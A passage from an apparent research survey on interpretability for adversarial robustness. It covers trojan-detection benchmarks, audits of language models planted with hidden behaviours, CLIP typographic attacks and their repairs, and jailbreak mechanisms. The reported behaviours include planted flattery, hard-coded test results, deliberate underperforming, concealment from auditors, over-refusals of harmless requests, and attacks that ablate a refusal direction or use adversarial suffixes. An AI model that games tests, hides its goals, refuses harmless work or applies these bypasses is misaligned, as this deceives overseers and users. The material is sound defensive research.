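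1. Make ten robust feature-level adversaries for a chosen source class and target class.
2. Record the activations they produce in the network's penultimate layer. Do the same for about 265,000 candidate patches, nearly all of them real images.
3. Reduce the weight of activations that differ a lot among the ten adversaries, and give the more successful adversaries more weight.
4. Select the 300 candidates whose activations point in the most similar direction to those of any adversary. Leave out candidates for which the network already ranks the target among its ten likeliest answers.
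5. Paste each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target the most.

In step 3, the weight of an activation is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that is negative. With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.75, and a standard deviation of 3 gives a weight of zero. The search therefore concentrates on what the successful patches have in common.

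The method automatically reproduced all nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet that the researchers knew of. They then attacked each of the 1,000 classes five times, aiming at the classes the network most often confused it with. Of the 50,000 real images this produced, 6.9% fooled the network on at least half of the source photographs. Pieces cut from real pictures of the target class did so 10.4% of the time, so an unrelated object worked about two-thirds as often as part of the target itself. Many of the faults are easy to describe. For example, a cat on an envelope makes the network answer "carton", and black and white birds make it answer "killer whale".

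The search is much weaker when the two classes have little in common. In 100 attacks meant to make the network classify clothing as vehicles or traffic signs, only one of 1,000 images worked at least half the time.

### How often people found the trigger

Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For each trojan, people had to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows their average scores for each type of trojan.

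| Method | Patch | Style | Natural feature | All 12 trojans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR (reconstructs small triggers) | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, target class, Fourier | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Feature visualisation, target class, CPPN | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
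| Adversarial patch (optimises pixels) | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Robust feature-level adversary, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Robust feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The Fourier versions of feature visualisation build an image out of waves, and the CPPN versions produce it with a small pattern-generating network. Both optimise the image for the same objective, but switching from Fourier to CPPN raised the score for the target class from 12% to 37%.

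No method reached 50% on average, but results differed greatly between trigger types. With the three best methods, people recognised most of the natural-feature triggers, while no method helped much with styles. The style triggers fool the network far more reliably than the natural-feature ones, so the strength of the fault does not explain the difference. The survey format may have contributed, because the options were words for the natural features and pictures for the other two types.

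The best method also varied by trojan. With images from the retrained generator, 96% of people identified the apple but only 1% identified the fork, while adjusting activations led 98% to identify the fork. Extra explanations can make the right one harder to recognize. The best method for each trojan averaged 72%, but people who saw all nine sets of images averaged only 49%. On the strawberry they scored 35%, about half the score for the best single method.

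Casper and colleagues also tried to replace the people with the image-text model CLIP. CLIP's highest score was 21%, for the Fourier visualisation of the target class, with which people had performed at chance level. Its lowest score was 6%, for the method that had helped people most.

### The 2024 competition

The same network contained four more trojans, which the researchers kept secret for a competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Entrants could try to beat the 49% record on the original 12 trojans, identify the secret triggers by any means, or both. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

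| Entry | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

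Yun and colleagues set the new record with an improved version of the retrained generator. Moore and colleagues came second with a method that reconstructs a trigger, describes it with CLIP and redraws it with a diffusion model. Tagade and Rumbelow used a form of feature visualisation that rewards variety. They observed that when they maximised the class score, stronger features unrelated to the trojan tended to obscure it.

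Nicolson's method produces words instead of pictures. It converts CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the network's activations, then uses the gradient to measure how strongly that direction affects the class score. To find a trojan, it searches for words whose directions affect the class score more in the trojaned network than in a clean one.

Yun and colleagues also compared the trojaned network with a clean one, and only these two entries found all four secret triggers. Such a comparison helps when checking a fine-tuned copy of a trusted network, but it doesn't help find a fault that the original network already had.

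The competition report concludes that several methods can now help people find patch and natural-feature trojans. Style trojans remained difficult for every entry.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

In a language model, the fault may be a tendency rather than a response to a single trigger, and the investigator has no list of possible faults to choose from. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each behaviour in two ways, on example conversations or on documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again by two methods, which gave 56 models.

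The investigator was also a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and submitted ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, an auxiliary model writes many varied plain-text openings, which the model under test continues outside the chat format.

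Tools that read or alter internal activations did worse than the best prompting tools. On the easiest group of models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in individual cases. For one model biased against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but two prompting tools reached 15.

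The investigator sometimes missed an answer that the explanation contained. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder flagged features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better investigators to miss fewer such clues.

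Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, got much better results by comparing the internal activations of each of 33 fine-tuned models with those of the original model on the first few words of unrelated text. An AI investigator that saw these differences identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for the best investigator limited to chat. It scored at least 4 out of 5 for detail on only 30% of the models. Naming a broad topic is an easier goal than AuditBench's, and the method needs the original model, much as the two best competition entries used a clean network.

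Sheshadri and colleagues cite two similar games played by people. In one, three of four teams found a language model's hidden objective. In the other, testers without access to the models' internals could not tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

Tools for finding fixed trigger phrases have higher success rates, but only under favourable conditions. A Microsoft scanner samples text from a model, which may repeat poisoned examples it memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the same sampling on a model whose trigger is obsessive talk about a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase, and only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger.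 The method in Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers part of a trigger phrase from the weights without running the model. It recovered 0 of 16 triggers when an attacker froze and disguised the layers it scans.

### How planted faults differ from natural ones

Planted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones. Fine-tuning creates an unusually strong link between trigger and answer, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The benchmark also specified which class to attack, while an engineer with an ImageNet network would have 1,000 classes to consider. Participants chose from eight options, so a person who would never have thought of a fork could still pick it from the list. The human scores are therefore probably optimistic.

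Minder and colleagues give the clearest evidence of this problem in language models. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data, no investigator's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. They conclude that the traces in such models are artificially strong.

Planted faults may also work differently inside the network. Gaperon is a family of language models whose makers planted harmless triggers during the original training. A short phrase makes the models switch from English to another language. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten attention heads most involved in the trigger with the ten that normally control the output language. The reported overlap scores correspond to three to six shared heads, so the trigger partly reuses the natural mechanism. But *Language-Switching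 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that in the middle layers the trigger's signal runs at right angles to the direction that normally represents language identity, and probes there still classify the text as English. A tool that looks for natural patterns can therefore miss a planted fault even when the fault shares components with natural behaviour.

A feature that responds to a trigger may not cause the resulting behavior. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined a trigger that makes a model switch languages. It found sparse-autoencoder features in the attention and MLP layers that fired reliably on the trigger, but turning them off rarely prevented the switch. Turning off features in the residual stream, which carries information between layers, could prevent it.

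The ground truth is also incomplete. Researchers know the fault they planted, but the network has learned many other associations that nobody recorded. For the punching bag, SNAFUE returned boxing gloves, which were not the trojan, but the network may well associate them with punching bags. A low score on a trojan benchmark therefore does not prove that a method is unfaithful.

For adversarial robustness, the largest gap is that these tests use visible triggers rather than small perturbations. Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the general public could recognise, because they wanted to test tools meant for people. A faint change to 150,528 pixel values can't be listed among eight survey options the way "fork" can. The methods that did best are built to avoid such noise-like patterns, so they are suited to finding objects and combinations of objects that mislead a network. Their scores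 don't show how well they would explain a failure under an ℓ∞ attack.

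## Locating and repairing a weakness in image-text models

Researchers know what to look for when they have planted a fault themselves, but they have to discover the faults that a network acquires in ordinary training. One of the best-studied examples is in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Writing "iPod" several times across a photograph of a meerkat makes CLIP classify the photograph as an iPod. Explanation methods helped researchers work out which words to write, and later which parts of the network to switch off.

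### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP has two encoders. One turns an image I into a vector u, and the other turns a text t into a vector v of the same length. CLIP trains on images and captions from the internet, and learns to give matching pairs a high cosine similarity,

sim(I, t) = u·v / (‖u‖·‖v‖).

To classify a photograph with CLIP, a user writes one sentence per label, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP outputs the label whose sentence is most similar to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no training on the labels.

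Suppose the vectors for "cat" and "goose" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a photograph of a cat has the vector (0.9, 0.2). Its similarities are 0.98 to "cat" and 0.22 to "goose". If writing "goose" on the photograph adds (0, 0.9) to its vector, the similarities become 0.63 and 0.77, and CLIP classifies the photograph as "goose".

Many CLIP models use a vision transformer as the image encoder, which cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, or token. An extra class token collects information from the patches through attention heads, and CLIP computes the image's vector from this token. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens, including the class token itself, and a token with more weight contributes more.

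### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP models with convolutional image encoders. They examined individual neurons using feature visualisation, the photographs that activated each neuron most, and pictures of English words. Many neurons responded to a concept in any form. One, for example, responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". They could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons, and another 18% responded to several unrelated things.

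Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed the attack when the team found that CLIP used text in images to classify them. The neurons' responses indicated which text might work. One neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and "$". OpenAI's summary of the study, *multimodal neurons*, gives an example in which dollar signs activated this neuron and made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank.

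To measure success rates, Goh and colleagues wrote each text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear classifier trained on CLIP's features then labelled the photographs. Without added text, 74.2% of the labels were correct.

| Text | Wrong answer | How the researchers found the text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | Inspecting neurons | 7.6% | 95.4% |
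| shark | Great white shark | Searching class names | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | Inspecting neurons | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | Inspecting neurons | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The best attack succeeded 97% of the time. Some class names worked well on their own, so researchers could have discovered that CLIP is vulnerable without analyzing its neurons. But the neuron analysis turned up words like "trash" and "meow", which a search through class names would have missed.

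These attacks exceed the usual small ℓ∞ budgets because they visibly change a few pixels by a large amount. They need no gradients or access to the network, only a pen and paper. The weakness is widespread. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of text attacks on household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which accuracy dropped by 26% on average.

### Misleading images from descriptions of neurons

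In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) automated the process of turning findings about neurons into attacks, using images that don't rely on written text. They studied neurons in the vision transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, and switching one off reveals little because others compensate.

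Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured what a neuron contributes through later attention heads, which they call its second-order effect. It equals

Σ pᵢ·aᵢₕ·(P·Wₕ·w),

summed over later heads h and tokens i. Here pᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, aᵢₕ is the attention that head h gives the token, w is the neuron's output vector, Wₕ is the matrix that the head applies, and P maps the result into the space that images and texts share. Each neuron's effect was significant for less than 2% of images. Replacing it with a multiple of one fixed direction, plus a constant, hardly changed CLIP's accuracy.

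Since texts have vectors in the same space, a weighted sum of word vectors can approximate each neuron's direction. One neuron's description included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet". This is superposition at work, and an attacker can use such overlaps:

1. Subtract the text vector of the correct class from that of the wrong class.
2. Select the 100 neurons whose directions are most closely aligned with the difference, whether positively or negatively.
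3. Score each word by its weight in those neurons' descriptions, multiplied by how far each neuron favours the wrong class. Keep the best 25 words.
4. Ask a language model to describe scenes that combine these words with the correct class, leaving out the wrong class.
5. Give the descriptions to an image generator.

The researchers removed any image that showed the wrong class or failed to show the correct one. The table gives the average number of images out of 100 that CLIP misclassified when the two classes were the only options.

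| Correct class → wrong class | Second-order effects | Effects of switching neurons off | Words closest to the class difference | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Most of the images failed to make CLIP misclassify them, even though it had only one wrong answer to choose from. But the method never optimises an image against CLIP, so its advantage over the other word lists is good evidence that the descriptions capture real associations. The evidence is weakest for birds and frogs, where results varied a lot across three repetitions.

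### Suppressing features

Early defences against text attacks required training. One fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images and blends the new weights with the old ones. Another learns a transformation of CLIP's output. Defense-Prefix, the usual point of comparison, learns a token that goes before the label in the text prompt and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. These methods do not require knowing which components cause the weakness.

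Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, first looked for the features that carry the text. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 features on the activations of a small CLIP model. They then selected each feature j in the last layer for which

average fⱼ on attacked images > average fⱼ on clean images + τ,

where fⱼ is the feature's activation and τ = 1. They added features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. This gave 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, which they set to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points.

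They tested the repair on three sets of objects with misleading words, many of them on sticky notes.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

Joseph and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but feature suppression alone beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, and by one point, which is about one of the dataset's 110 images. Combining the two methods gave a stronger result, scoring five points higher than Defense-Prefix alone on Disentangling.

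### Switching off the heads that read

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) repaired CLIP in *Dyslexify* by switching off attention heads. They first trained probes on the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the written word rose sharply in the second half of the network. Attention layers added the information about the word and MLP layers tended to reduce it, so they focused on attention heads.

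They ranked the heads by the share of attention to patches that falls on text:

T = average over images of (attention to text patches / attention to all patches).

If a head gives 0.4 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to patches with text and 0.3 to other patches, its score is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5. Words were added at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or no text, so that the location of the text was known.

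The Dyslexify algorithm then chooses which heads to switch off:

1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and remove its contribution to the class token, along with those of the heads already chosen.
2. Measure accuracy on labelled clean images and on copies with misleading words.
3. If accuracy on the attacked copies has not improved, restore the head and skip it. Stop after ten skips in a row.
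4. If clean accuracy is at least one point below the original model's, restore the head and stop.
5. Otherwise, leave the head off and return to step 1.

The table shows results on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple alternative, which detects and blurs text in the image before CLIP classifies the image.

| Model | Heads switched off | Clean accuracy, before → after | Accuracy under text attack, before → after | Blurring, under text attack |
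|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

The largest gain was 22 points. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of the original on ImageNet-100, but ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a set of aircraft photographs and 1.2 on food.

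Because a head can attend to text without causing the mistake, Hufe and colleagues fixed the class token's attention to itself at α in the chosen heads and rescaled the rest to add up to 1 − α. In the example above, α = 0.8 leaves 0.1 for the text, while α = 0 gives it 0.5. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. Since the image and the weights stayed the same, this is direct evidence that these heads carry the written word into the class token.

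Blurring printed words gave higher accuracy under attack than Dyslexify on all five models and hardly affected clean accuracy. However, blurring has to run on every image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no further computation. Someone who only wants protection from printed words may still prefer blurring. Dyslexify's main advantage is that it shows how the error arises.

On ViT-L, Dyslexify scored higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 (71.0% vs. 62.2%) and PAINT (76.4% vs. 71.8%), but much lower on Disentangling (60.6% vs. 82.8%). Dyslexify needs no gradients. It took about a quarter as long as Defense-Prefix on ViT-B and about the same time on ViT-L.

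### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images to decide which heads to switch off. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) remove this requirement in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They also argue that a head can attend to a word without passing on its content, so they train a variant of a sparse autoencoder with separate features for each head and examine what those features respond to.

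The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's own image space, between the images that most activate a feature. A feature for Siamese cats has a high score because its images look alike, while a feature for writing has a low score because it may respond to a product label, a book cover and a watermark. The method selects heads whose average score is more than one standard deviation below the mean for their layer. It doesn't need class labels or images with added text.

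A second score uses images with words added at the edge. For a feature of a given head, the attribution of patch j is

aⱼ·(gⱼ − Σₖ aₖgₖ),

where aⱼ is the attention to the patch and gⱼ measures how well the information from that patch matches the feature. The attribution is positive if the patch supports the feature more than the attention-weighted average does. The score compares the average positive attribution on text patches with that on other patches.

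In the selected heads, the class token then attends only to itself, which is the α = 1 case of the earlier test. The table averages results over five CLIP models. The last column gives results on ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image editor added neon signs, billboards and other writing.

| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
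| No defence | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Clarity Score with gate | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% | 74.8% |

The largest gain, 46.9 points, was for one model on Disentangling, which has fewer than 200 images. The advantage on PAINT is doubtful because Hufe and colleagues' published figures for Dyslexify average 72.2% there.

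According to the abstract, clean accuracy falls by up to 1%, but the Clarity Score version lowered the largest model's by 3.3 points. Liu and colleagues reduced this loss to 0.4 points with a gate that switches off a head only when its output is unusually large for that head. They chose the gate's threshold by measuring accuracy on attacked images, so the gated version needs labels.

Switching off random heads worked much less well. In each model, Liu and colleagues tested 20 random sets of late heads, each as large as the set chosen by Clarity Score. Across models, the average change under text attack ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 8, compared with gains of 13 to 23 for the chosen sets. On the largest model, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen one.

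The Clarity Score can fail when the images used to compute it contain the same few words. CLIP represents images with the same word as similar, so features that detect writing appear to respond to one kind of object. With a five-word vocabulary, the correlation between the score and a head's measured effect dropped from 0.61 to 0.17 in one model and from 0.28 to zero in another. Measuring similarity with an image model that was never trained on text fixed the problem.

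The trained dictionary isn't essential if images with added text are available. Ranking heads directly by gradient predicted their effects slightly better than the text attribution score did. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) had already replaced the dictionary with random directions in each head's output.

### Reading ability and larger models

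Dyslexify makes models ignore written words in images, which also makes them worse at reading. It reduced accuracy on a word-recognition test by 8 to 30 percentage points. With a short list of possible words, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues recommend the repaired models only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading.

Skin cancer diagnosis may be such a case. Misleading labels lowered one medical model's accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly, to 84.4%.

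Dyslexify protects only the class token, but many larger vision-language models pass all the patch tokens to a language model, which makes them harder to repair. Liu and colleagues instead set the entire output of the selected heads to zero in the image encoders of such models. The results below are for multiple-choice questions about images with misleading text, at the easiest of three difficulty levels.

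| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 49.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 74.1% | 75.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 63.6% | 63.7% |

For Gemma-3 12B, random heads worked about as well as the selected ones at the easy and medium levels. The detailed account of CLIP's reading heads has therefore not yet led to a strong repair for these systems.

*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) avoids the problem by editing the image. It replaces suspicious text with two irrelevant phrases in turn and checks whether the model's answers agree. This works on closed models, with a reported recovery rate of 67.9% to 75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5% to 1.1%.

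### Altered attacks

Hufe and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, arguing that an attacker cannot differentiate through the choice of a written word. This is a weak reason, because an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever fools the repaired model. Goh and colleagues found several of their attacks by simple search.

Liu and colleagues expect their repair to cover changes of wording and font. When they replaced real words with scrambled letter shapes, the ranking of heads by text attribution stayed much the same, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.79 in two models. They did not test heavily warped or very faint text, or attacks aimed at heads that the method leaves on. Switching off the heads that process text also gives no obvious protection against attacks that use pictures without writing, like those that Gandelsman and colleagues generated.

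### Imperceptible perturbations

Dyslexify can rank heads because the attack occupies a known part of the image. But an ℓ∞ perturbation can change every patch. If every patch counts as attacked, the score T equals 1 for every head and can't be used to rank them.

CLIP can also lose much of its reading ability and still recognise objects, because the two abilities depend on partly separate attention heads. Small perturbations, however, may exploit the same components that recognition needs. In the earlier linear model, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and input (1, 1, 1), the first feature accounts for 1 of the 1.75 points by which the attack lowers the score. Switching off that feature would remove most of the attack's effect, but it would also lower the clean score from 1.5 to −0.5, making the answer wrong even without an attack.

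The selection rule of Joseph and colleagues doesn't depend on location, so researchers could apply it to PGD images. But it might not isolate a small set of features, because in the ResNet-18 networks that Gorton and Lewis studied, PGD images activated many more dictionary features than clean images did. An attacker could also compute new gradients through the repaired network and find a perturbation that uses the remaining components. The studies of CLIP repairs don't report accuracy under PGD, so they don't show whether switching off the reading heads affects such attacks.

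## Internal signals in language models facing adversarial prompts

An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, is an input written to bypass a language model's safety training, usually to get an answer to a request the model would otherwise refuse. As with an adversarial image, the attack doesn't change the correct response, which is still to refuse. But the attacker isn't limited by a perturbation budget, and can reword the whole request or bury it in hundreds of thousands of words of other text.

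A model's internal activations can help defend against adversarial prompts in two ways. They can provide a signal, a number that rises during an attack, which can be accurate even if nobody knows what it responds to. Researchers can also use activations to explain why an attack works, then test the explanation by changing the model or the prompt and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

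### The refusal direction

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector of activations at every layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of these vectors that controls refusal. They computed

r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions),

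using 128 instructions of each kind. They did this at every layer, for each of the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply. On a further set of instructions, they then selected the difference that best controlled refusal while changing little else.

Suppose the average activations are (4, 3) for harmful instructions and (1, −1) for harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, r = (3, 4). Its cosine similarity with a new activation measures how strongly the direction is present. The similarity is 0.96 for (4, 3) and −0.14 for (1, −1).

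A difference between averages could reflect anything that distinguishes the two sets of instructions, so Arditi and colleagues tested its effect in 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction from the activations sharply reduced refusals of harmful instructions, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

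Anyone who has a model's weights can also use this finding to attack the model. With the direction permanently removed, Qwen 14B complied with 84.3% of a standard set of harmful requests. After the same change, Llama-2 70B complied with only 4.4% of the requests when its default safety instructions were included, but 62.9% when they were left out.

Arditi and colleagues then added a string of text called an adversarial suffix to the end of 128 harmful instructions for Qwen 1.8B and measured the strength of the refusal direction at the last token. The direction was strong for the original instructions and remained so with a random suffix of the same length, but the adversarial suffix reduced it to about the level of harmless instructions. The eight attention heads that normally contributed most to the direction attended to the adversarial suffix instead of the harmful request.

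The random suffix is a good control because it shows that extra text alone doesn't suppress the direction. But the evidence comes from one suffix and one small model. To show that the shift in attention causes the failure, researchers would have to restore the heads' attention to the request and see whether the model refuses again.

Zou and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial suffixes hardly change how a model represents harmfulness, which seems to conflict with this result. Both findings can hold if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in multilingual models, Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that they do. Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and a model could still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak had suppressed the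 refusal. A detector should therefore measure the harmfulness signal, since the attack may have removed the refusal signal.

Refusal also involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that were too vague. The directions differed, but steering along any of them had much the same effect on behaviour. Sparse autoencoders showed that the kinds of refusal share a core set of features and each add a few of their own, which may explain this.

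### Tracing one adversarial prompt

The refusal direction shows that an attack has suppressed refusal, but not which steps of the computation failed. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced those steps for a prompt that partly succeeded against Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024.

Lindsey and colleagues first trained a replacement model that imitates the original's MLP layers with 30 million sparse features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They then drew an attribution graph for a given prompt, in which nodes represent features and edges show how one feature affects another. Additional error nodes represent whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. They took the original model's attention patterns as given and didn't try to explain them. Because the graph describes the replacement, they treated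 it as a hypothesis about the original model and tested it by suppressing or activating features there.

The prompt was a disguised request for bomb-making instructions. Claude gave some information in its first sentence and then refused to continue. When asked directly, it refused immediately. In the graph for the direct request, features for "bomb" and "make" activated features for making a bomb, which then activated features for harmful requests, and those led to the refusal.

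With the disguised prompt, the model produced the dangerous word piece by piece, and its internal features never combined the pieces, so nothing triggered a refusal before the word appeared in the output. Even then, the model did not refuse immediately. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that it had not connected the word with the request for instructions. To test this, they artificially activated a feature for making a bomb at that point, and the model could then refuse immediately. Activating more general bomb features raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

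The refusal eventually came at the start of a new sentence, so the researchers changed the prompt to try to delay it. The change made the attack somewhat more effective. However, when they suppressed the features that mark a new sentence, the model refused directly only if the researchers held attention patterns fixed. If the patterns could change, it continued to comply. An important part of the mechanism therefore depends on attention, which the graph leaves out.

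Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, traced a less disguised version of the prompt, which the model refused. They had expected it to refuse for the same reason it refused the direct request, but the graph contained no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. This suggested that the model would also refuse a harmless question in the same format. When they tested this with ordinary prompts, the model declined to explain how to detect a bomb, which confirmed a false alarm in its safety training.

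The graph did not show why the model refused, because the features for harmful requests traced back mostly to error nodes. Some features were also easy to mislabel. One appeared, from its published example texts, to be specifically about making bombs, but it responded even more strongly to a username that contained the word.

A person can check these explanations, and both led to correct predictions about new prompts. But they are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases captured only a small part of the mechanism. The method also can't screen live traffic, because people have to label and group the features in each graph.

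### Linear probes on live traffic

A probe is fast enough to check every token. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's second generation of classifiers against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their linear probe computes

pₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here aₜ contains the activations from all layers at token t, and w and b are the weights and constant learned during training. The system raises an alert when pₜ exceeds a threshold.

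One unusual token could trigger a false alarm, so the system averages the values of w·aₜ + b over recent tokens before applying σ. If four successive values are −3, −3, 4 and −3, the third alone gives a probability of 0.98, while their plain average of −1.25 gives 0.22. In training, each label covers a whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The loss therefore gives most weight to the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score on the harmless opening adds little to the loss.

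The probe adds little computation because the protected model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. An earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the protected model's size.

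When the probe's score is high, the final system passes the conversation to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

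Paid participants also attacked the system. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

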